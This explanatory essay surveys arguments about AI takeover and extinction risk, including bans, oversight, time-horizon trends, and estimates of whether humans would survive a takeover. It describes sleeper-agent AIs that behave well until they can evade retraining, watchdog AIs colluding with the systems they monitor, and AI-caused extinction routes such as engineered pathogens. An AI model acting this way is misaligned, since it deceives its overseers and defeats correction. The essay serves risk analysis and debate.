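| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw in the plan. |
| AI systems | An AI that runs social media steals a more general AI and seizes power with it. Once robots can run the economy alone, the AIs use the remaining humans as raw material. |

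Only the last story has an AI that sets out to take over. In the three stories where humans are the killers, the machines could be perfectly aligned with their owners, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent those outcomes. The story in the first class does not fit it neatly, because its robots kill human protesters "as pests", which is hard to call unintentional.

The five classes cover every possible case only because Critch and Tsimerman define them that way. They give no probabilities, and each story is so detailed that it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. Their standard is also broader than extinction, because it includes the death of *almost* everyone. The robotics company's vaccinated staff might well survive, and a small group of survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

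## What reasons are there to expect that humans keep control?

Most people who have estimated the risk from AI, including most of those who work on AI safety, think humanity will probably survive. Some expect that AI will never become dangerous enough to threaten humanity, or that governments will stop it in time. Others expect ordinary training to give AI tolerable goals, or expect people to catch dangerous systems before they do irreparable harm. Gradual progress in AI and slow social change would make several of these outcomes more likely.

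### AI might never become dangerous enough

Cappelen and colleagues define their technical plateau strictly, so an AI that couldn't take over by itself but could help terrorists kill everyone would be past it.

One argument that AI progress will plateau is that intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale, in which case "far more intelligent than humans" might not mean anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids this problem by imagining a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. Such a mind could be extremely dangerous even if no one could measure its intelligence. A more modest argument is that language models will run out of human writing to learn from, or that they can't learn to plan without a new design.

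The modest argument looks much weaker now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics. AI can evidently go beyond the human writing it learned from, at least where a computer can check the answers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a broader measure called the "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend held, the time horizon would pass a working month, about 170 hours, in September 2027.

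The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated earlier progress, but the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so it can't explain the progress since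 then.

Even people who know the measure well have trouble forecasting it. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast "much too conservative". The November figure of 27 hours was close to her forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

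The hope that AI progress will plateau now rests mainly on work that a computer can't check. Developers can train a model on code or mathematics by rewarding correct answers. They can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to appear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that it can't. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

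Real work also looks harder for AI than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply that AI can handle real research tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, compared with a projection of 26.7 hours for the best models. Naam discusses the objection that some of the requests at these companies may be impossible. If a sixth of them were, even a perfect agent's success rate would barely exceed 80%.

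Unreliable AI is a reason for hope, because a takeover would need many steps to go right. A plan with twenty steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. An AI could retry any step that failed unnoticed, but a failure that people noticed might end the attempt.

The gap between AI's ability at checkable work and its judgement may not last, however, if AI speeds up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic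 removed most of the most informative parts before publication, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. A general halt in AI progress in the next few years looks unlikely. A lasting weakness in judgement is more plausible, but it would protect people only if AI couldn't do serious harm without good judgement.

### Governments might stop development

A ban would keep people safe even if the science turned out to be easy. MIRI campaigns for one, and the founder of PauseAI expects most of humanity's chance of survival to come from a pause.

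Cappelen and colleagues describe increasingly severe bans. Governments could allow today's systems and forbid stronger ones, but it would be hard to say exactly which systems count as stronger. They could forbid machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. The practical way to enforce a ban is to control hardware. Large models need special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to make, so governments could restrict how buyers use them or stop factories from producing the most powerful ones.

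Governments first have to believe in the danger. Most Americans took it seriously by September 2026, so an earlier comparison by Dario Amodei is out of date. In an interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, he said that industries had submitted to the state in the world wars because people could see an emergency, while AI had only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) noted that opinion pieces in major American newspapers were calling for "something, anything" to be done. Butterick, a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies, doubts that stories about rogue AI lead to realistic policies.

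Believing that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough to make companies stop developing it, because they are in a race. Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. A company that stops alone gives up all its profits and lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. All ten might prefer that everyone stop, but none of them can make that happen alone. Stopping also gets harder as people come to depend on AI in their work and private lives.

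Cappelen and colleagues see three ways around these obstacles. Public debate might persuade the major governments to ban AI, as it helped to end slavery, or rulers might ban it because it threatened their own position. AI systems might argue for a ban if they didn't want to create improved successors. Finally, a bad accident could convince doubters and give rivals something obvious to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused it.

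Whether an accident leads to a ban on AI depends heavily on its size. If an AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban AI, but such an accident is much less likely than a small one that people would soon forget. The AI must also have clearly caused the accident, and it mustn't seem that a minor fix could have prevented it. A near miss might be enough. Cappelen and colleagues even consider a fake accident staged by people who want a ban.

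Accidents have stopped or slowed the development of some technologies, but harm does not always lead to a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Cappelen and colleagues say that nobody has built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured no one, although the Vogtle plant in Georgia has since added two reactors. But air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, and neither has led to a general ban.

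The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in 2026 was an early test of the accident theory. AI systems were clearly responsible, but development continued. The damage was far too small to end an industry, and companies could hope to prevent a repeat by adjusting the agents.

None of the historical bans has held back a technology for a thousand years, the kind of time frame Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. This is a good objection to relying on a ban forever, but it matters less if a ban only has to last until researchers solve alignment.

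### Ordinary training might be good enough

Humanity could survive alongside AI systems that don't share its values. Cappelen and colleagues point out that this requires only that the systems have no reason to destroy people. An AI might care about nothing but obscure mathematics, for example, or prefer to explore space.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, described in 2023 how ordinary training might produce an AI that is not indifferent to what people want. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, which teaches it many human concepts, possibly including the idea of doing what a supervisor actually hopes for. They then reward particular behaviour, and if the model already has that concept, a small amount of reward may be enough to make it act on it. Fooling the supervisor is also a human concept, but an AI of roughly human ability might find that too risky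 if people carried out even basic checks.

Karnofsky thought a lot depended on what people reward. An AI has little opportunity to cheat if people approve or reject every step, but it may learn that deception works if they reward only the final result of a long task. He found the situation in 2023 fairly encouraging because the best models had learned almost entirely by prediction, with very little reward. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, has produced much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, according to Newsroom America.

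Cappelen and colleagues have other doubts about this hope. Companies want to sell AI workers, and a good worker must care about its firm's success. Since firms are often in conflict, developers will deliberately build AIs whose goals clash with those of many people. Even if an indifferent AI flew off into space and left humanity in peace, its developers would try again to build one they could use.

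The argument about firms supports a weaker conclusion than extinction. Human employees also work for companies with clashing interests, and nearly all of them obey the law. AI workers might do the same, but only if they expect someone to enforce it.

Today's models give this hope some support, because they mostly do what people ask. Even in the worrying cases of 2026, models were often too committed to goals that people had set, or that the models thought people had set. If training gave models more or less random goals, one might expect their failures to look more random too. But no model has yet been able to disobey without any risk of correction, and a badly aligned AI waiting for such a chance would also behave well today.

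### People might catch dangerous systems

If some AI systems turn out to have dangerous goals, humanity would have to rely on oversight. Researchers are trying to build lie detectors that compare a model's statements with its internal representation of the truth, and shutdown mechanisms that an AI can't resist.

Karnofsky also had hopes for simple checks and balances. Developers could train AI watchdogs to make the best case that another AI is dangerous, and people could investigate a random sample of the accusations to keep the watchdogs honest. The watchdogs might conspire with the systems they watch, but Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) argues that AIs planning a revolt would have to discuss it at great length, which people could notice. Two AIs with different strange goals might also have no more reason to side with each other than with humans.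 Yudkowsky fears that superintelligences could make binding agreements by mathematical reasoning, without sending messages that people could intercept. Alexander expects AI to become good at safety research before it can do that.

Cappelen and colleagues argue more generally that safeguards must become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. If the safeguards have a 0.1% chance of failing each year and any failure is fatal, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving ten years but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. A 90% chance of surviving a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

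A small yearly risk doesn't always add up to disaster, because safeguards can improve. If the risk started at 0.1% and shrank by 1% of its value each year, the total would stay below 10% forever. AI might also help improve the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues reply that danger and safety will grow at uneven rates, so safety may sometimes lag behind, and one such period could be enough for disaster. They also expect safety to encourage risk-taking, because researchers will keep building more powerful systems as long as nothing goes wrong.

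This is a strong argument against expecting oversight to work for thousands of years while AI grows more powerful. It is much weaker for the next decade or two, when moderately good safeguards might be enough to keep humans in control until there is a ban, a solution to alignment or a slower pace of development.

### Progress might be gradual enough to learn from

Alexander put the chance of doom at about 33% in March 2023. His main reason for optimism was that a long series of weaker AIs will come before any AI that could kill everyone.

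Alexander thinks AI will be able to prevent a catastrophe under ideal conditions before it can cause one under hostile conditions. What he calls a "world-killer" would have to invent superweapons in secret while people tried to stop it. Not even Einstein could have done that, he argues, so AIs as clever as Einstein should arrive first. People could run millions of them, give them all the computing power and data they needed, and carry out any experiment they suggested. These AIs might solve alignment or prepare defences, such as a vaccine against a virus that a later AI would otherwise have used. Their failures might also teach people how to fix the next generation, or frighten governments into slowing down.

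Pessimists answer that the AIs helping humans may be sleeper agents. Alexander imagines an AI that people trained to bake cakes, but which wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies 94% of this desire, and a strange crystal would satisfy 99.9%. The AI knows that people would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it bakes cakes and waits. Human traitors tend to get bored, feel guilty or give themselves away, but an AI might not. If many of the helpers are like this, people can't rely on them to guard against an AI that tries to destroy the world.

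Alexander thinks the outcome depends largely on how single-minded AIs become, and at what level of intelligence. If they pursue one goal above all else when they are only slightly cleverer than people, he expects humanity to die. If that happens much later, he expects people to muddle through. He thinks the outcome also depends on how easy superweapons are to make, how suddenly AI improves, and whether people would react sensibly to catching a few AI sleeper agents.

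Alexander also asks whether people can check a solution to alignment that they couldn't have found themselves. Many people can confirm that calculus works, though it took Newton to invent it. But Newton's theory of gravity also looked correct, and only Einstein noticed that it was subtly wrong. Alexander hopes some routes to alignment are easier to check than others. If an AI offered a method for reading other AIs' thoughts, for example, researchers could try it on many test systems.

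The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Mathematics has turned out as Alexander hoped, because software can verify an AI's proof even if nobody trusts the AI, but no such software exists for safety research. Part of that research is designing good tests for AI, which METR's staff found the models bad at. If AI helps mainly with work that a computer can score, it could speed up the development of more capable systems more than alignment research.

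There may also be less time than Alexander pictured. He asked readers to imagine AIs as clever as human geniuses in the 2030s and AIs capable of destroying the world in the 2040s. AI has arguably already reached the level of human genius in mathematics. If AI research permanently ran at twice its former speed, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it might, ten years of warning would shrink to five.

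### Humanity might simply be lucky

In 2023, Karnofsky argued against the idea that survival requires a miracle. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%, even assuming that the field of AI safety would stop growing and make no surprising discoveries.

In his story, training works well enough on AIs of roughly human ability that safe ones greatly outnumber dangerous ones. People then put the safe ones to work. These AIs might find a cheap way to align much stronger systems, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards, or get so good at repairing security holes that people can contain even extremely capable AI. Safety research wouldn't have to keep up with AI progress forever, because one decisive result could be enough.

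Karnofsky considered three main objections. First, AI might quickly surpass human ability before any of this could happen, although he thought even a gap of a few months might allow a lot of useful work. Second, perhaps no AI can reach human ability without developing ambitious goals of its own. Third, attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous AIs could defeat many safe ones. He gave each objection less than a 50% chance of being right.

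That leaves room for a lot of pessimism. If the three objections were independent and each had a 49% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 13%. Karnofsky's "above 10%" is compatible with this and isn't far from MIRI's view that extinction is more than 90% likely unless governments act aggressively. Alexander reports that Karnofsky gave 50% on a related question, so he was probably much more optimistic than his minimum suggests.

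The two camps differ more about what to do. People who expect doom without a miracle tend to focus on buying time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks ordinary improvements, such as better standards, security and relations with regulators, also raise the odds of survival. He expects society to handle AI badly, but compares its efforts to a mosquito net with large holes, which can still prevent malaria.

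### Society might change slowly

Even a very capable AI can't run a power grid until somebody connects it to one. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that people should think of AI as a technology that transforms society, like electricity or the internet, and not as a separate species with plans of its own.

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues set out a related position when they founded a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions exactly as they are. In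 medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs quickly, but trials take years, so they want to know how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

In MIRI's account of a takeover without miracle technology, an AI has to wait until people have handed over enough weapons and power stations. If armies and electricity companies take decades to do that, people have decades to notice problems and change course.

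But slow institutions would offer less protection against an AI that needs only its developer's computers. AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone else, and Anthropic's research may have doubled its pace while hospitals were still deciding which AI products to buy. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they plan to test regularly whether agents can carry out open-ended research, partly to get an early warning.

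They also favour many kinds of defence besides alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so it won't be enough for a few companies to align theirs. Resilience is society's ability to withstand damage and recover. A city that can run its water supply by hand loses less when somebody uses AI to break into the control system. Such measures are most useful against accidents and misuse, which might otherwise grow into something worse. They would help less against a superintelligence that planned an attack to leave no survivors, but they would make such an attack harder to prepare.

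### How traders divide their hopes

Yudkowsky set up a prediction market on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet play money on what the reason will be if AGI goes well. The prices below were recorded no later than February 2026, when the market had 593 traders.

| Why AGI turned out okay | Price |
|---|---|
| Developers train an AI on human data, reward it for kindness, and this just works | 19% |
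| Progress is gradual enough for earlier discoveries to solve later problems | 18% |
| Something wonderful that none of the other options describes | 16% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading developers manage it in time | 9% |
| AI does the alignment research | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and solves alignment through a tremendous effort | 6% |
| A new kind of AI that is much easier to align overtakes today's | 6% |
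| Early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating | 5% |
| A worldwide halt lasts until humans can enhance their own intelligence or find another way to safety | 3% |
| All other options | 9% |

No single reason has as much as a fifth of the total. The two options in which alignment proves fairly easy have a combined 28%, while the two that depend on humanity deliberately delaying AI have 9%. In an earlier snapshot of the market, with 559 traders, gradual progress and the unspecified wonderful thing each had 8%, roughly half their later shares.

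The prices don't measure how likely a good outcome is. They would add up to 100% whether traders thought AGI had a 90% chance of going well or a 1% chance. Yudkowsky also warns on the page about the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, since each story gives readers another chance to overrate its probability.

Yudkowsky's definition of "okay" is far stricter than survival. The outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value of the best possible future with AI, and people now alive must not die or suffer another awful fate. A future where humans flourished on Earth forever but AI kept nearly all the other galaxies for some worthless purpose would not count. Yudkowsky has called the 20% threshold arbitrary and personal, and one trader called it "ridiculously, insanely high".

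The small prices deserve little weight because the market is due to close in 2200, so traders have hardly any reason to correct a mistake. One trader reported pushing an option from 1% to 8%. In that option, an unaligned AI happens to want a universe full of cheerful life and treats existing humans well.

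## Could humans survive after losing control to AI?

Humans could lose control to AI without dying out. If AI took over, Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would die, while Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. They disagree mainly about whether an AI that doesn't share human goals would still have some small reason to keep people alive.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

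In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. Plants, animals and human bodies contain energy that it could use to get its projects going sooner. It would also want the sun's energy, and if it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that the AI could take both sources and would get more energy that way.

People could also cause problems for the AI. If humanity has just built one superintelligence, it might build another that could seriously rival the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all indefinitely while they tried to evade surveillance.

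Some people argue that AI might spare humans, since humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that cow numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow good meat. Many of today's horses are alive only because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, but Soares thinks that giving a superintelligence even a tiny amount of lasting concern for people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

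Greenblatt agrees that if AIs had full power and no reason at all to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industry on a scale that might boil the oceans. But he thinks the AIs would probably have some reason to spare them.

### The price of sparing everyone

Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, an AI could get the same energy from about ten days of sunlight. Christiano replies that this energy is negligible compared with what the AI would lose by keeping the Earth habitable, since it would have to build its industry more slowly. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

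A delay would leave an AI with fewer resources because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that waiting a year loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. If an AI cared about human survival even that much, it would spare people. Christiano points out that an equally slight preference for killing people could lead it to do so.

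A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research objected that an AI that cared slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit money on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, so an AI that liked humans a little might still prefer to use that galaxy for something else.

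Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a tiny share of whatever one has, no matter how much that share could accomplish. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people who care mostly about total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Humans show that minds can have this kind of concern. But they are a single example, and an AI's goals would come from a very different process, so we can infer little from them about how often training would produce such concern.

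Greenblatt originally estimated about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, including any motive from trade. One reader put the chance at 10–15% at most, arguing that if developers had managed to give an AI real concern for people, alignment would have gone well enough to prevent the takeover.

Greenblatt sees a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed too long, or it might be racing other AIs. It might also never get around to protecting people, as human organisations rarely get around to easy tasks unrelated to their main work. Multiplying the 85% chance that a small motive exists by the 80% chance that it is enough gives about a 70% chance that it protects people from the AI's industry. With the sceptical reader's numbers, the chance is about 10%, and neither side has a good way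 to measure the probability that matters most.

### Trade and rivalry

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive to trade to someone who did, such as aliens it expected to meet. Greenblatt thinks it would be enough for a tiny fraction of the powerful beings in the universe to spend a modest part of their wealth this way.

But the buyers might not want what humans want. Some might prefer keeping humans in a zoo, or an untouched copy of humanity in storage, to a free society on Earth. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

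Humans themselves would have little to bargain with. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The punishment argument is weaker for a deal with aliens, who might be as powerful as the AI.

Rivalry between AIs could protect humans or endanger them. If several AIs were about equally strong, one that cared a little about humans might be able to protect them from the others. But the argument that sparing people takes few resources works best for an AI that has already won. In a war between AIs, getting ahead by a few days could decide which one ends up with most of the universe, so even a short delay to spare people could matter. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to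 die after a takeover.

Greenblatt adds that if even some of the AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others agree to prevent it or fight them. Having more rogue AIs also makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from starting a pandemic. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Rivalry between AIs would therefore protect people mainly if the AIs could enforce an agreement that covered humans.

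### Matolcsi's offer to a future AI

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests giving an AI a selfish reason to be kind. If, in some possible future, humans solve alignment and their descendants settle much of the universe, those descendants could run a huge number of simulations of civilisations about to build AGI. The simulations could be realistic enough that a newly built AI couldn't tell it was in one.

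Whenever an unaligned AI took over a simulated world, the people running the simulation would watch what it did. To pass the test, it would have to leave the humans alone, stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and change its own code so that it could never harm the humans. It would have to make that change before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. An AI that passed would get ten real planets, while one that failed would at best get a computer to run on.

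An AI that took over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. If it cares only about how many planets it controls, then by sparing humanity it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is a simulation. Sparing humanity is therefore the better bet if the AI thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If the delay to its industry would lose it more than one planet, the simulators could offer a larger reward.

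Matolcsi considers this a form of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Humanity's successors would do their part by giving up planets they could have used themselves.

Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, had already argued against similar hopes. He saw no particular reason to expect anyone running a simulation to reward an AI for kindness to humans. When readers suggested something close to Matolcsi's plan, he conceded that it might work but raised three objections:

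- **Success may be too unlikely.** If humanity had almost no chance of solving alignment, an AI could ignore the possibility that human descendants were testing it. Soares puts this partly in terms of quantum physics.
- **The survivors may not know what to offer.** One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would have trouble working out which kind had killed people elsewhere.
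- **They may not want to pay.** They might get more enjoyment from using the planets themselves.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors could make up for a low chance of success by running more simulations, unless the chance was extremely low. They wouldn't need to guess an AI's goals either, because they could observe the AI in the simulation and reward it accordingly. This seems to answer the second objection.

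On the third, Matolcsi thinks a few willing people could cover the cost. Readers objected that nobody alive today can bind people in the distant future, any more than a child can make their adult self spend a fortune on action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of their money. The promise is harder to keep if the wealthy descendants no longer fear for their own lives, so Matolcsi wanted to make it in advance.

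Another reader pointed out that an AI that had killed everyone could also run simulations, to reassure younger versions of itself that they were probably not in a human test. It might put more resources into its simulations than the humans put into theirs, especially if it had been far more likely to win in the first place.

Matolcsi concludes that there is a strong case against putting the chance that AI would kill every human above 80%. But he admits that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. Offering such a reward also wouldn't stop an AI from killing billions if that helped it take over before a rival did, since it would value victory far more than a few planets.

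### How Greenblatt gets to half of humanity

Greenblatt combines three causes of death in his notes for Redwood Research. The percentages all suppose a takeover.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes the Earth unlivable or uses it up | 25% | 15% |
| The struggle for power, including failed attempts to take over | No figure; kills 25% of people on average if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5% if industry hasn't caused extinction |
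| AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |

An AI's slight concern for humans could remove the risk from industry more easily than the other risks. An AI with this concern would still kill people if that made its victory much more certain. The struggle for power could therefore kill almost no one or most of humanity. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more dangerous in this struggle, because they would find it harder to secure power without killing people. But an AI might avoid bloodshed to keep human allies while it still needed them.

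He gives less weight to the possibility that an AI would want to kill people. An AI might develop strange preferences about humans because they feature heavily in its training, but he expects that most AIs, on reflection, would want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive.

The chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds another quarter of humanity and brings expected deaths to about half. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, including some where everyone dies and others where almost nobody does.

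Greenblatt's estimate also depends on his definitions. He counts a person as dead if AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different, but as alive if they agree to have their brain scanned and run on a computer. He thinks an AI might keep people in shelters while it destroyed the biosphere, or keep them only as software, which might use as little as a trillionth of its resources. Because his limit is 300 years, the 25% would also include a case where an AI left people in peace for two centuries and then destroyed them.

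Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In a comment, he raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25%. He didn't give a new total, but if the 25% also refers only to industry, adding the other causes from the table brings the chance of extinction to about a third.

### A small toll or a total one

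John Clark Levin thinks superintelligence will probably kill either a very small share of people or all of them. Levin gives a 63% chance that it kills under 1% of people and only an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The other 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny remnant lives in zoo-like conditions.

Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. If AI industry threatened to boil the oceans, humans would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI that killed billions as a side effect but let the rest live would need an oddly balanced attitude to human life. Levin also expects defences to fail all at once. For example, hospitals keep deaths low during a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

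Levin thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and motives would kill around half of humanity, just as only a narrow range of speeds and angles in a plane crash would kill around half the passengers. Most plane accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That number follows if the 63% consists of futures without a takeover and the middle group loses half of humanity on average. Under those assumptions, a takeover would have a 78% chance of leaving humanity extinct or reduced to a captive remnant, about three times Greenblatt's original figure for extinction. Levin's small death tolls would then come almost entirely from futures in which people keep control.

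The argument about resistance is strongest while people can still do an AI serious harm. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself almost perfectly from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that secure could ignore a rebellion or put it down without killing everyone. Levin, however, doubts that a rogue AI would be so calculating. Today's models often defy people while hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and a much stronger AI might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

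### How hard it is to kill everyone

People live on every continent, unlike airline passengers, who are all in one aircraft. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, points out that to wipe out humanity, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes the project, which Vermeer carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat.

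Nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction. The nine nuclear powers have over 12,000 warheads, but people are too scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most material to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease worried the team more. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 survivors, although 5,000 people scattered around the world might never find one another. To cause extinction, an AI would still have to reach isolated communities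 that the diseases had missed.

The third method was to heat the planet by making huge quantities of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's report, which calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An attacker could also combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. A small, impoverished population of survivors might also die out in a later natural disaster.

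The report lists four things an AI would need for any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to deceive or persuade people. The need for maintenance is a serious obstacle today, because a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations would soon shut down the AI too, but this obstacle would disappear if robots could do the work.

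The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to three methods chosen by people less clever than itself. One reader replied that the Observatory should have named another method. That is a fair request, but people's failure to think of a fourth method is weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't find one.

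The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. By this comparison, an AI might need to kill only about 0.01% of a population to rule the rest. Survivors in remote places would then be much less of an obstacle, because the AI could spend centuries finding them instead of having to kill everyone at once.

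RAND also concluded that extinction by these methods wasn't plausible unless somebody intended it. That conclusion doesn't cover an AI that already runs the world and builds industry without regard for people, which is the main danger in Greenblatt's estimate. The RAND work is therefore good evidence that a sudden attack by an AI with limited powers would leave survivors, but much weaker evidence about whether humanity would last once AI was in charge.

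### Is this kind of survival worth much?

Soares has given little thought to whether humans would survive a takeover, for example on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He cares mostly about whether the universe's resources go towards a wonderful future. By this standard, bare survival on one planet is only slightly better than extinction.

Christiano also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, and he considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt says that learning whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people probably shouldn't change what anyone does now, because either figure is a good reason to prevent a takeover.

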